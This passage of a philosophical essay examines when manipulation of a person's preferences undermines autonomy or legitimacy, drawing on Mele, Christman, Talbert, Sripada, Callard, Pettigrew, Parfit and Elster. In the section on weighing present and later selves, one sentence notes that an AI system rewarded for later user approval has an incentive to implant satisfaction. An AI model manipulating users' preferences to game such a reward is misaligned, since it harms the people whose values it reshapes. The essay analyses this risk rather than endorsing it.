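Alfred Mele's best-known case against Frankfurt, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, concerns two philosophers. Ann is very productive and Beth is less so. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has a team of brainwashers secretly give her Ann's whole hierarchy of values. Afterwards, Beth reflects on her preferences, finds that they fully support a life of philosophical work, and embraces that life wholeheartedly. Ann does too, but she developed her values "under her own steam". Mele calls Beth's condition "ersatz self-government".

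Ann and Beth are alike in every psychological respect that matters to Frankfurt and differ only in their histories. If Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, a theory based only on a person's present state of mind can't explain why. The contrast between Daniel, who patiently learned to love jazz, and Elsa, whose cult drugged her into loving it, is less decisive because the drugs might have left Elsa unable to think clearly. Frankfurt could object to that without mentioning her past.

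De Marco and Cyr introduce the debate in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* with more violent versions, also written by Mele. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but sometimes felt guilty, so he deliberately rid himself of the guilt. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists implant Chuck's values in her overnight. She remembers her old life, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now values, and kills him. Many people would blame Chuck for the murders he commits but would not blame Sally for killing her neighbour.

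Anger at the psychologists might distract us from Sally's own guilt, so De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who undergoes much the same change because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. Anyone who excuses Natalie can't be doing so because someone wronged her. Like Sally, though, she had no say in the change.

### Christman's three conditions

Christman proposed asking people about both a preference and the process that gave it to them. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes the three conditions a desire must meet.

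1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance.
3. The reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The first condition allows for people rarely paying attention to how their tastes form. A man who picked up his love of fishing from his grandfather at the age of six needn't have thought about it at the time, as long as he wouldn't have objected if he had. The second excludes people who failed to object because they were drugged or hypnotised. The third is deliberately weak, requiring only that the person's beliefs and preferences contain no obvious contradictions. Christman didn't want to demand objectively good reasons, because then a desire could count as someone's own regardless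 of what she thought of it.

He also didn't rule out any particular method. He argued that for any process that seems to destroy autonomy, we can imagine someone who would freely want her choices formed that way. A woman who hires a hypnotist to make her enjoy running, for example, has chosen the method herself, even though it is unusual.

Daniel easily meets all three conditions. He paid attention to the change throughout, welcomed it, and was thinking clearly. We would have doubts only if he had deceived himself, for example by mistaking a wish to impress his friend for a love of the music. Elsa fails the second condition. She may never have resisted the change either, which might seem to satisfy the first, but the drugs and psychological techniques help explain why she didn't object.

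Finley's enthusiasm for jazz came from a recommender system. They didn't attend to that process, so we have to ask what they would have done if they had. Suppose someone had told Finley in the second week that the service was showing them more jazz each day because it kept them watching. If Finley would have shrugged and kept watching, their love of jazz meets the first condition. If they would have been annoyed that a company was filling their evenings and switched to something else, it doesn't, even though the videos they watched and their resulting enthusiasm are the same in both cases. A preference that meets the first condition could still fail the second if Finley would have shrugged only because compulsive viewing had left them too tired to think about it.

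Christman's conditions also work better than Ammann's criterion of self-direction for the girl who grew up among her parents' jazz records. She didn't direct the change, but she has no reason to object to it.

### Values that a person cannot shed

Mele objected that Christman's third condition required only the past reflection to be rational. A man might take up smoking at 20 after thinking it through calmly, and then find at 45 that he can't stop although he thinks he should. Nothing is wrong with how he acquired the desire, but he no longer governs it. Christman replied in a letter that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too, which Mele welcomed.

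A person can feel some inner conflict and still govern herself. Mele describes a sprinter at the starting line who hears a shout and feels a weak, passing desire not to run. Because spectators have played pranks before, she has a policy of ignoring shouts unless she sees something in her way, so she runs. Her reluctance doesn't make her desire to run any less her own. That might change if she judged it best to stay put but couldn't control her desire to run.

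Mele's own proposal combines history with present control. He calls a value practically unsheddable if the person can't get rid of it, given how she and the world actually are. On his account, such a value isn't autonomously hers if someone produced it by bypassing her capacities for controlling her mental life. These capacities would include weighing evidence, directing her attention and deciding which of her desires to encourage. Ann used them to form her values, while the brainwashers bypassed Beth's.

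If a person can give up a value, its origin matters much less. Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and can drop any of them at will. She had no part in acquiring them, but she can choose whether to keep them, so Mele sees nothing to prevent her from holding them autonomously.

Christman's and Mele's tests can give different results. If Finley would have resented the feed, the love of jazz fails Christman's first condition. It would probably still pass Mele's test, because Finley can probably lose interest in jazz, and the videos arguably worked through Finley's attention and enjoyment instead of bypassing them. Christman's condition is more relevant to whether the change was legitimate, because it concerns whether Finley would have objected to the process, and Finley's complaint would be about what the company did. Mele's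 test, which concerns whether Finley is stuck with the result, is more useful for deciding whether to treat the love of jazz as Finley's own today.

### When the same process shaped the person's reflection

Historical tests still rely on the person's judgment, so they have trouble with the woman whose religious upbringing taught her to feel ashamed of doubting. The same shame could lead her to approve of the upbringing as well as the values it gave her.

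Christman was aware of this. He pointed out that a manipulator could give someone a coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life. He also criticised Robert Young's suggestion that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from, because strong enough conditioning could make them identify with it even then. Christman's second condition is supposed to exclude such cases, but a judge must then recognise the impairment without relying on the person's own opinion. This is fairly easy with drugs or lack of sleep, but much harder with the woman who is ashamed to doubt, since she reasons well about everything else.

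Waiting doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Mele has suggested that someone like Beth is an inappropriate target for blame only "for a time". Talbert asks what could change. Beth is already a sophisticated adult, and if the brainwashing spoiled her approval of her new values on the first morning, it will also affect her approval ten years later. But ten years of criticism, disappointment and exposure to other ways of living might test those values, provided the brainwashers left her able to respond to such things.

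Christman's first condition raises a separate problem of evidence, because nobody can observe how Finley would have reacted to a warning that nobody gave. The reaction may also depend on the wording. "We noticed that you like the saxophone" would provoke less resistance than "we make money when you can't stop watching". Telling Finley now would provide some evidence, but Finley already loves jazz and may forgive the company for that reason. It would be more informative to know whether Finley resisted similar steering before, for example by turning off automatic playback or complaining about targeted advertisements.

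Philosophers also disagree about how much reflection to require. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that minimal versions of rational self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples, while more robust versions exclude people we would ordinarily call autonomous. It proposes judging instead whether people's actions flow from their substantive commitments. Christman maintains in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that the reflection he requires doesn't take more self-knowledge than citizens can manage. A judge can partly avoid the dispute by using the conditions to find faults, because it is hard to show that someone reflected well enough but often possible to show that she was drugged or deceiving herself.

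### Whether the values are hers anyway

Talbert agrees with Frankfurt that Beth's new values are her own. He says the dean wronged her badly, but that this matters for judging the dean's conduct, not for deciding whose values they are. They inform her judgments and explain her actions, as other people's values do. If a stroke had changed her in the same way, nobody would have violated her rights, but others would be dealing with the same person.

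Suppose Beth, in her new zeal for success, deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. Talbert thinks Ann can reasonably blame Beth. Telling Ann otherwise would mean asking her to treat the injury like a mauling by a wild animal, even though Beth decided, calmly and on reflection, that Ann's interests didn't count.

He accepts that some manipulation does remove responsibility. In the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashed soldiers act in ways that have nothing to do with their own values. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on every radio he saw, without wanting music or news or seeing anything good about the radio being on. If such an urge were strong enough, the person wouldn't be to blame for acting on it, whether it was implanted or had some other cause. Beth is different because she sees reasons for what she does.

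Talbert also argues that historical theories have no natural stopping point. Chuck seems responsible for his cruelty because he worked at it. But only someone who already found a killer's life attractive would have chosen that project. If Chuck must also be responsible for finding it attractive, we have to look for an even earlier choice, and eventually we reach a child who found himself with certain inclinations.

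This regress is a serious problem for anyone who says that people must have made their own values. It is less serious for Mele, who requires only that nobody has bypassed the person's control in certain ways. However, his approach has trouble with people who were designed from the start. Mele himself describes a goddess who creates a zygote so that the man it becomes will perform a particular act thirty years later. Many people think the man isn't responsible for the act, but as De Marco and Cyr point out, the goddess did all her work before he had any capacities to bypass. This problem matters in the debate about free will, but it matters less when judging a change of preference, because the goddess didn't change anything the man already wanted.

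More ordinary examples also raise doubts about historical tests. Some new parents and religious converts report radical changes in what they care about, which they neither foresaw nor controlled. Few people would tell a mother that her devotion to her baby isn't really hers because it took her by surprise. Mele could reply that nobody manipulated her, but then he would have to say why Natalie's storm is different. Perhaps the difference is that the mother's love grew as she cared for and responded to her baby, while Natalie woke up changed.

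Several philosophers take positions in between. Michael McKenna has suggested that people like Beth are fully responsible for what they do after the manipulation but not for the character they act from, whereas Ann can be responsible for both. John Martin Fischer thinks manipulation can take away people's autonomy without taking away their responsibility.

Talbert's argument about blame is persuasive, but it doesn't make the change legitimate. He calls the dean's treatment of Beth offensive, and that judgment depends on how her preferences were changed. Someone advising Beth could therefore say both that the dean had no right to change her and that her love of philosophy is now her own. The first is a reason for her to complain, or to ask for help if she wants to change back. The second is a reason not to change her back against her will.

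### A man raised to kill

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) studied why ordinary people judge that a manipulated person isn't free. All 240 participants in his first study read about Bill, who hates Mrs White. Bill thinks clearly about his values, decides to kill her, does so, and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses what he did. Half the participants then read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and secretly raised him to want her dead. The other half read that another family had adopted Bill before Dr Z could start, and that he came to hate her by chance.

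In the version without manipulation, 91% agreed that Bill killed of his own free will, compared with only 36% in the version with manipulation, even though Bill endorsed the killing in both. So most people don't seem to share Frankfurt's view, at least if they take Bill's endorsement at face value.

Sripada suspected that participants were reacting to damage they imagined Dr Z had done to Bill's mind. So he asked them whether Bill had acted on false information or in ignorance of right and wrong, and whether the killing reflected who Bill was "deep down inside". Statistically, their answers accounted for 82% of the effect of the manipulation on judgments of free will. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

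In a second study, 120 people read the manipulation version with an extra paragraph in which Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs White and wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse. This time 66% said he had killed of his own free will. The extra information closed 30 points of the original 55-point gap, even though who raised Bill and why stayed the same.

| What participants read | Agreed that Bill killed of his own free will |
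|---|---|
| Dr Z never raised Bill | 91% |
| Dr Z raised Bill to kill | 36% |
| The same, but Bill was well informed and knew right from wrong | 66% |

Sripada concludes that people care about damage to someone's capacities and not about where the person's values ultimately came from. The second study is good evidence that information matters a great deal. The 82% is less convincing, because two of the three statements about Bill's deeper self mentioned Dr Z. One was that Bill killed only because Dr Z wanted him to. Participants who had just read that Dr Z never raised Bill would reject that statement whatever they thought about Bill's deeper self. When Sripada analysed the statements separately, the two that mentioned Dr Z accounted for about 45% and 33% of the effect, and the third for only 17%. A 25-point gap also remained in the second study, so some participants may have cared about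 Bill's history for its own sake.

The study can't establish whether people are right, and it concerns free will rather than legitimacy. Many who thought the well-informed Bill was free would presumably still condemn Dr Z for raising him that way.

### Adults with settled values, and children

Bill's case differs from Sally's because he had no settled adult values for Dr Z to erase. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates his condition in a form that covers Sally but not Bill. By this version, someone isn't responsible for an action if four things are true:

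- For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- He was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, which he neither consented to nor brought on himself, suddenly and radically transformed them.
- As a result, he can't bring himself to act otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulation gave him and that are radically unlike his old ones.

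This cautious claim leaves out most of the changes a judge is likely to meet. A cult that takes eighteen months to change a recruit hasn't changed her suddenly, and an advertisement rarely transforms anyone radically. Mele says only that his condition doesn't excuse people in these cases, not that they are responsible.

Mele doesn't require people to have helped form their own values, because he can't rule out that a being like Athena could be responsible for the first thing she does. He also doesn't think every implanted attitude removes responsibility. He describes Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Brain surgeons replace this belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most people would deny him that credit.

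Children are harder to judge, because they have no long-standing values of their own making. Mele imagines Mike, a little rascal, and Mickey, a nice boy just old enough to be responsible for what he does. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with ones like Mickey's, and the next day he is kind to a playmate. McKenna thinks how children acquire their first values makes no difference to their responsibility, because it is "dumb luck" either way. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit for this kindness. He also thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey if the manipulators had given him a rascal's values. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had some control over his old values, even if not enough to make him responsible for them.

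Mele's reason also suggests how ordinary upbringing differs from what the manipulators did. Parents who spend years coaxing a rough boy to be kind may change his values just as much, but he sees how other children react to him and adjusts along the way. Mike had no chance to do that.

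## Checking consent beforehand and approval afterward

The boy whose values changed overnight was asleep, so he could neither agree nor object. An adult can often do either. Although it seems presumptuous for anyone else to complain if a woman agrees to a change beforehand or is glad of it afterward, she agrees before she has the new values and then uses those values to judge the change.

### Agreeing to something one can't yet appreciate

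A patient who consents to an appendectomy has a good reason to, because she wants to stay alive and will still want that afterwards. Someone who takes a music course hoping to come to love classical music seems to have no good reason to consent, because she doesn't yet have the love that would make the course worthwhile. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, explains this puzzle with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she already cared about. A man who joins a gym for his health and expects to end up liking exercise is in this position, and his health gives him a good reason to consent. If the new value doesn't follow from the student's existing values, it seems to be something that happens to her rather than something she does.

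Callard answers that people can partly appreciate a value and want to appreciate it more. The student has an inkling that there is something in the music. She pinches herself to stay awake at concerts and arranges to go with a friend so that she won't back out. She measures herself by the listener she hopes to become, not by her present tastes. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic" because it combines something that appeals to her now, such as her teacher's approval, with a value that she will fully grasp only later. Callard's earlier chapter, *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), adds that such a learner knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Her consent can't be fully informed, but she has some idea of what she is consenting to.

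Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain how people come to value something new. He used to detest running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. Running gradually became easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage. He also thinks that people seldom understand their goals completely, and that a music student can explain why she studies music by pointing to people she respects who love it.

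Someone judging a change doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both accounts suggest useful questions. One can ask what the learner could say at the start about what she hoped to gain, whether she would have refused a shortcut that gave her the grade without teaching her to appreciate the music, and whether she could watch and talk to people who already had the value. Katsafanas points out that the learner has such models in all of Callard's examples. A music student can meet devoted listeners and people who gave up, while a recruit to a secretive group may meet only members chosen by the leaders.

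We can't tell from Callard's account which teachers to trust. She writes that the full justification for such a pursuit can come only at the end, but a cult recruiter can also promise that everything will make sense in a year. The recruit may have an inkling of the peace the group offers, admire its members and work hard to become like them. Callard does require learners to take part in the change, with teachers helping rather than doing the work for them. This rules out Elsa's drugs but not ten hours of supervised meditation a day. It helps to ask what would show that the pursuit was a mistake. A student who is still bored after two years of concerts can conclude that classical music isn't for her. But if the group treats every doubt as proof that the recruit needs more training, nothing she experiences could lead her to conclude that the group isn't for her.

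Consent can also be suspect because of where the preference behind it came from. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) describes a patient who agrees to surgery so that she can continue a certain kind of work, which novels, films, school lessons and her parents have all taught her she should do. The post suggests that her consent may not be completely effective, even though her preference is genuine and there is nothing wrong with altruism. Applied strictly, this reasoning would invalidate much consent, since most people learn from their surroundings what work is worth doing. It seems a better reason for the surgeon to ask more questions than to refuse to operate.

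### Ulysses and the psychiatric patient

Some people consent in advance to having their later wishes ignored. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and keep him there if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tighten the ropes, and hardly anyone thinks they wronged him.

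Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a more familiar example. At one o'clock, he prefers spending five minutes on social media to spending none, and none to thirty. Once he logs on, he will want to stay for thirty, and after he logs off, he will wish he had stopped at five. He could install an app that cuts him off after five minutes. Many philosophers think that taking away an option someone would have chosen reduces that person's autonomy. Pettigrew says the answer in this case depends on whether we mean his autonomy at 1:05 or over his life as a whole, and he leaves the question open.

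The app is easy to defend because his preferences change back. He wants the same thing at 1:00 and at 1:31, and the app overrides only a short disagreement in between. Ulysses' preferences also change back once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens.

Psychiatric advance directives apply this idea to illness by letting a person who is well state how she wants clinicians to treat her during a future episode. Some people also ask clinicians to override any refusal they make during the episode, an arrangement often called a Ulysses contract. Suppose a teacher with bipolar disorder has twice given away her savings during manic episodes, and both times thanked the hospital a month later for stopping her. She writes that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for four nights in a row and starts giving money away, her doctor should admit her for up to three weeks, whatever she says. Her history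 is good evidence that her preferences will change back, other people can check the signs she lists, and the admission has a time limit.

The doctor might still mistake a real change of mind for an episode. Two cases in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) show how hard it can be to tell. Bill, a lifelong atheist who prides himself on facing death without religion, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* that she goes back every day of her trip and finds God. She is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Brenda has changed, while Bill is only tempted to act against values he still holds. On that view, if both had once written "no priests", Bill's friends would have more reason to follow the instruction than Brenda's would. But Brenda's conversion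 was only days old, and Bill won't live long enough for anyone to see whether his wish would have passed. Pettigrew's own atheism may also affect his judgment, since a priest might well say that Bill had finally seen the truth.

It is also unclear how much a signature can authorise when the agreement concerns someone's body. In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) argues that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect their bodily integrity. She doubts that either earlier consent or later approval keeps the consent valid after they revoke it. If Sun is right, the directive alone can't justify injecting the teacher while she refuses. Her doctor would need another justification, such as that she is currently unable to make the decision. Sun thinks the rules for property are probably different, so freezing the teacher's bank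 account may be easier to justify than sedating her.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's 1984 example of the Russian nobleman concerns a change that doesn't reverse. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young socialist count who will inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to do so. Years later his father dies, and Pyotr, now thoroughly bourgeois, asks Anna to cancel the document.

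Parfit expects us to agree that Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because people can normally release others from promises made to them. He argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the man she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it, just as a son can't release his father from a promise made to his mother.

Ulysses can thank his crew once the sirens' song fades, but Pyotr won't return to his earlier outlook and thank Anna. She has to choose between his earlier and later outlooks, both of them settled. Parfit's explanation doesn't clearly favour the earlier one, because if the older Pyotr really is a different person, the young Pyotr gave away someone else's inheritance.

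Our sympathy for the peasants may also influence our judgment. Suppose the young Pyotr had despised them and made Anna promise to evict them all, and had grown kinder with age. The promise would have the same structure, but few people would want her to keep it. Pettigrew's own variant also has a generous outcome. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects that by retirement he will want it to go to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should. This is easier to accept than Pyotr's arrangement, partly because the older Fernando keeps the other nine tenths.

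If people always had to stick to their earlier plans, someone who planned her whole life at 20 could never act on anything she came to care about later. Pettigrew sees no clear reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control.

### Agreeing to the method, and being able to stop

Because people have preferences about how their preferences may change, they can also set terms for the methods others use to change them. A woman who is curious about a religious community might welcome arguments, books and an invitation to its services, but not want anyone to flatter her, keep her up all night or turn her against her family. She can agree to these terms even though she can't yet know what faith would be like, because she already understands what flattery and sleeplessness are. Agreeing on methods therefore partly solves the problem of consenting to an unfamiliar value.

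Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could ask users before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell a user that it had inferred a liking for 1970s musicals and ask whether that was right. Asking beforehand would require the system to predict its own effects, and users would probably soon tire of the questions. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, if a man loves football passionately and faintly wishes he liked opera, that wish doesn't entitle anyone to make him stop loving football.

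Being able to stop midway can matter more than agreeing at the start, because people know more by then. Suppose the woman is thinking of joining the community for a year, and believes the year is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to her. If she has to stay for the whole year, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so she should decline. Now suppose she will know after a month how it is going, and leaving then would limit her loss to 1. The expected value is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so she should try it.

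This calculation assumes that after a month she can still recognise a bad outcome and act on it. If the community has taught her by then that wanting to leave is a sin, or has spent her savings, her right to leave will do little to protect her. It would help if she arranged in advance to spend a weekend away with her sister after three weeks.

In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason also describes consent as something that happens over time. People usually imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with children before deciding to become parents, so the moment of decision is only part of a longer process. This matters most for changes that can't be stopped halfway. For example, nobody can try out adopting a child for a month and then give the child back as if nothing had happened. People need more time and information before such changes because they can't back out once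 the change has begun.

The drinker whose clinic wouldn't release him for a month needed the opposite arrangement, because he expected to want to leave on the third day. The clinic could compromise by letting him leave 48 hours after he asked. A craving might pass in that time, but he would still want to leave if he had changed his mind after careful thought.

### Being glad afterward

Small children can't consent to their education, so a natural way to justify it is by their later approval. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent", which concerns what a child will come to welcome, not what he welcomes now. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977, but critics attacked it so effectively that Chwang, in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, describes it as "dead in the water" before trying to defend it. Chwang argues that the objections to later consent either apply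 equally to prior consent or fail.

A change in someone's preferences can easily cause them to approve of it afterward. It can't cause consent given beforehand, although that consent can also be ignorant or manipulated. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into loving philosophical work, would presumably thank him. If her thanks made the brainwashing legitimate, a dean whose cruder method left her resentful would have wronged her, while one with a perfect method would not. The reasoning is also circular, because her approval can justify the change only if her new values deserve to be trusted, which depends partly on how she got them.

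Gladness can mislead even when nobody has manipulated anyone. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child who faces no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but her future gladness is a poor reason not to wait.

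One reason is that it ignores what she prefers now. Pettigrew also argues that gladness relies on the wrong comparison. Suppose a reader who has no preference between two books would afterwards rate having read them as follows:

| | Bleak novel | Cheerful novel |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the bleak novel | 3 | 1 |
| After reading the cheerful novel | 5 | 8 |

She will be glad of her choice whichever book she reads. But the bleak one would leave her with something she rates at 3, and the cheerful one with something she rates at 8, so Pettigrew would tell her to read the cheerful one. Whether she is glad depends only on how the numbers within a row compare, but to decide between the books she has to compare the 3 with the 8.

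A similar problem arises in public policy. One way to evaluate a law that influences people's choices is to ask whether it makes them better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, which change what people care about, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

### Weighing present and later selves

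Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves and taking a weighted average of their ratings. He suggests giving more weight to selves that share more with the present self, such as memories, beliefs and values. A past self can also receive more weight for having made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

Leaving past selves aside, suppose a man rates a change at minus 6 now, would rate it at plus 10 afterwards, and rates no change at 0 throughout. If his present self has weight *w* and his later self has the rest, the change is worth

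*w* × (−6) + (1 − *w*) × 10 = 10 − 16*w*

This is above zero if *w* is below 10/16, or 0.625. If he gives his present self 90% of the weight, the change scores minus 4.4 and he should refuse it.

Now suppose a drug would make his later self rate the same change at plus 100. The average becomes 100 − 106*w*, which is above zero if *w* is below about 0.94. With the same 90% weight on his present self, the change scores plus 4.6, so he should accept it, even though the only improvement is how much he would enjoy having made it. This creates an incentive to implant satisfaction, both for him and for anyone whose success depends on his later approval, including an AI system whose objective rewards that approval.

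Pettigrew calls a closely related problem the Stoic objection. If all of a person's selves count equally, it can be rational for her to adapt her values to the world instead of improving it. Research he cites found that police training makes recruits value conformity more, so someone who would dislike the job now might have reason to take it because it will change her. That may be tolerable, but by the same reasoning it could be rational for a campaigner to learn to like an oppressive society if she would end up liking it enough. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of this kind monstrous.

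His main reply is that a later self should count for less the further its values are from present ones. The drug then has two opposite effects, since it raises the later self's rating but lowers its weight. Pettigrew gives no formula for how quickly the weight should fall, and the answer depends on this. Suppose the two selves count equally when the later rating is plus 10, 16 points above the present one. At plus 100 the gap is 106 points. Using the gap as a simple measure of how far the man's values have moved gives these results:

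| How the later self's weight falls | Its weight relative to the present self at +100 | Score at +10 | Score at +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | +2 | +47 |
| In proportion to the gap | 0.15 | +2 | +7.9 |
| With the square of the gap | 0.023 | +2 | −3.6 |

If the weight falls only in proportion to the gap, the drug is still worth taking. The weight has to fall faster than that for the man to accept the ordinary change but refuse the drug.

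Pettigrew also considers giving no weight to selves with morally unacceptable values. This would deal with the campaigner who came to love oppression, but not with a drug that made someone ecstatic about stamp collecting. Another possibility is to put every self's ratings on a common scale, with its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, so that no drug could produce a rating of 100. Pettigrew rejects this because if someone imagined ever more horrible tortures, his worst outcome would keep getting worse, so his rating of a lemon ice cream would rise even though he enjoyed it no more than before.

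A more basic limitation for judging legitimacy is that these weights depend on how far someone's values have moved, not on how they moved. If patient study and brainwashing would leave a person with the same values, the average gives both the same score. Pettigrew offers his theory as an account of rational choice, and he thinks rationality places few constraints on the weights. Someone may reasonably choose weights for her own life, but if a judge chose them for her, that choice would largely determine the verdict.

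### Approval that is worth more

One repair is to count a person's approval only if they still approve after learning how the change came about. Sunstein and Thaler's version of the "as judged by themselves" test for nudges works this way. It catches many deceptions, since a man who learns that fake testimonials got him interested in a savings plan will often lose interest. Pettigrew's 2021 chapter describes a case that the test misses. A man who is firmly against adopting a child gives in after his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on him. He comes to love the child so much that when the government reveals what it did, he says he is glad it did.

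He may be glad to have his child without approving of the method. To check whether he approves of it, we could ask him whether the government should do the same to his sister, who doesn't want children. His love for his own child gives him no reason to say yes. Deborah could likewise love her child and still advise a friend with the virus to wait three months. But this question won't detect every case of brainwashing, because a devoted convert may be eager for her sister to have the same treatment.

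A person's approval of how her preferences were changed is better evidence that the change was legitimate if people can go through the same process and come out disapproving. Suppose 90 in 100 former pupils of a good school approve of their schooling, and 95 in 100 converts to a cult approve of their brainwashing. One person's approval then gives no reason to think she went to the school rather than the cult. Better evidence for the school is that the ten pupils who don't approve can say they hated it without losing their friends, and that fewer pupils approve in years when the teaching was bad. If the cult's converts are equally grateful however it treats them, their gratitude isn't evidence of how they were treated.

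Requiring both consent beforehand and approval afterward would rule out the cases of Beth and the adoptive father, since neither agreed to what happened. But it would also rule out everyone's early education, and it would allow the case of a recruit who agreed because of a lie and no longer minds. The requirement works best for drastic changes in adults, with an honest description of the method at the start.

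Approval is most trustworthy when the person judges by standards the change didn't give her. When the teacher with bipolar disorder thanks the hospital, she is judging by values she held before the episode. A convert can't return to her old outlook as the teacher did, but she may have kept some of it. If she cared about honesty before she met the recruiters and still does, we can ask her whether they were honest with her. Her new faith may influence her answer, but she will have to reconcile that answer with a standard she didn't learn from the recruiters.

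## Judging whether the person is better for the change

A woman hopes to run the company she works for. For ten years it passes over her and every other woman there in favor of men with weaker records, and her hopes fade. She now sincerely prefers a quieter job two levels down. Nobody lied to her or cut her off from her friends. She never resisted the change, and she is content with the outcome. Most tests of how a preference arose find little wrong here, but many people will feel that something has gone wrong.

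Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, uses an example like this to show why satisfying people's preferences may not make their lives go well. Her new preference is adaptive, meaning that it formed because another option was closed. Suppose she rated the two jobs as follows:

| | Top job | Quieter job |
|---|---|---|
| When she was ambitious | 10 | 4 |
| Now | 3 | 7 |

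Promotion would once have made her better off by 6, but would now make her worse off by 4. A board that cared only about satisfying its staff could keep refusing to promote women and truthfully report that this had not made her worse off.

Jon Elster raised this problem for utilitarianism, which in one common form recommends satisfying people's preferences as far as possible. His *Sour grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only satisfaction matters, keeping the grapes from him does no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he expected to go without them, so his indifference can hardly justify giving them to someone else.

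Adapting may still have been good for the woman. As long as the top job stays closed to her, she has gone from a life she rated 4 to one she rates 7, if both ratings use the same scale. So she may have responded sensibly to an unfair situation, and anyone judging the change has to assess her response and the situation separately.

### Deliberate and unnoticed adjustment

Elster objects only to some of the ways people give up aims they can't achieve. A violinist with a permanently injured hand might decide to put her energy into teaching and work at enjoying it. Elster calls this character planning, and his main example is the Stoics, who trained themselves to want only what was in their power. The fox makes no such decision. His preference changes "behind his back" because he can't reach the grapes, and Elster thinks a preference formed this way isn't autonomous.

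Since people can't always tell whether they adjusted deliberately, Elster looked for other signs. People who adapt without noticing tend to belittle what they can't have, while people who plan tend to find more to like in what they can have. Unnoticed adaptation also tends to go too far. The passed-over manager might come to despise everyone who wants to run a company, when losing interest would have been enough to spare her disappointment. Unnoticed adaptation also tends to reverse quickly once the option opens again. If she applies for the top job the week the board changes its policy, her contempt for it was probably sour grapes.

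Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, explains why these signs occur together. He thinks that such people work up scorn for what they can't have and habitually dwell on its faults, but still desire it. This explains the quick reversal, but it also means that the person may have preferred the top job all along, despite their resentment. In that case there is no new preference to judge.

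Luc Bovens proposed another sign in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), where he argues that a person's preferences are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. One way to apply this is to look at related preferences. If the manager says that power doesn't interest her, but envies a friend who runs a hospital and urges her niece to aim for the top, her view of this job doesn't fit the rest of what she wants. If she has also stopped envying her friend, she has probably changed more thoroughly.

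The signs are less useful in the middle of the range. Breakey points out that someone who burns an ex-lover's photographs, or tells himself to grow up, is deliberately shaping what he wants, though far less systematically than a Stoic. Nobody can check for reversal while the option stays closed. And after fifteen years without a chance at the top job, the manager might turn it down because she no longer has the skills or contacts for it, so her refusal wouldn't prove that her preference was independent of the barrier.

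### Causes that work only while hidden

Colburn thinks the trouble with the fox's preference is that he can't know the true explanation for it and still hold it in the same way. He calls an explanation covert when it meets three conditions:

- A set of true facts, together with general laws such as those of psychology, makes it inevitable that the person has the preference.
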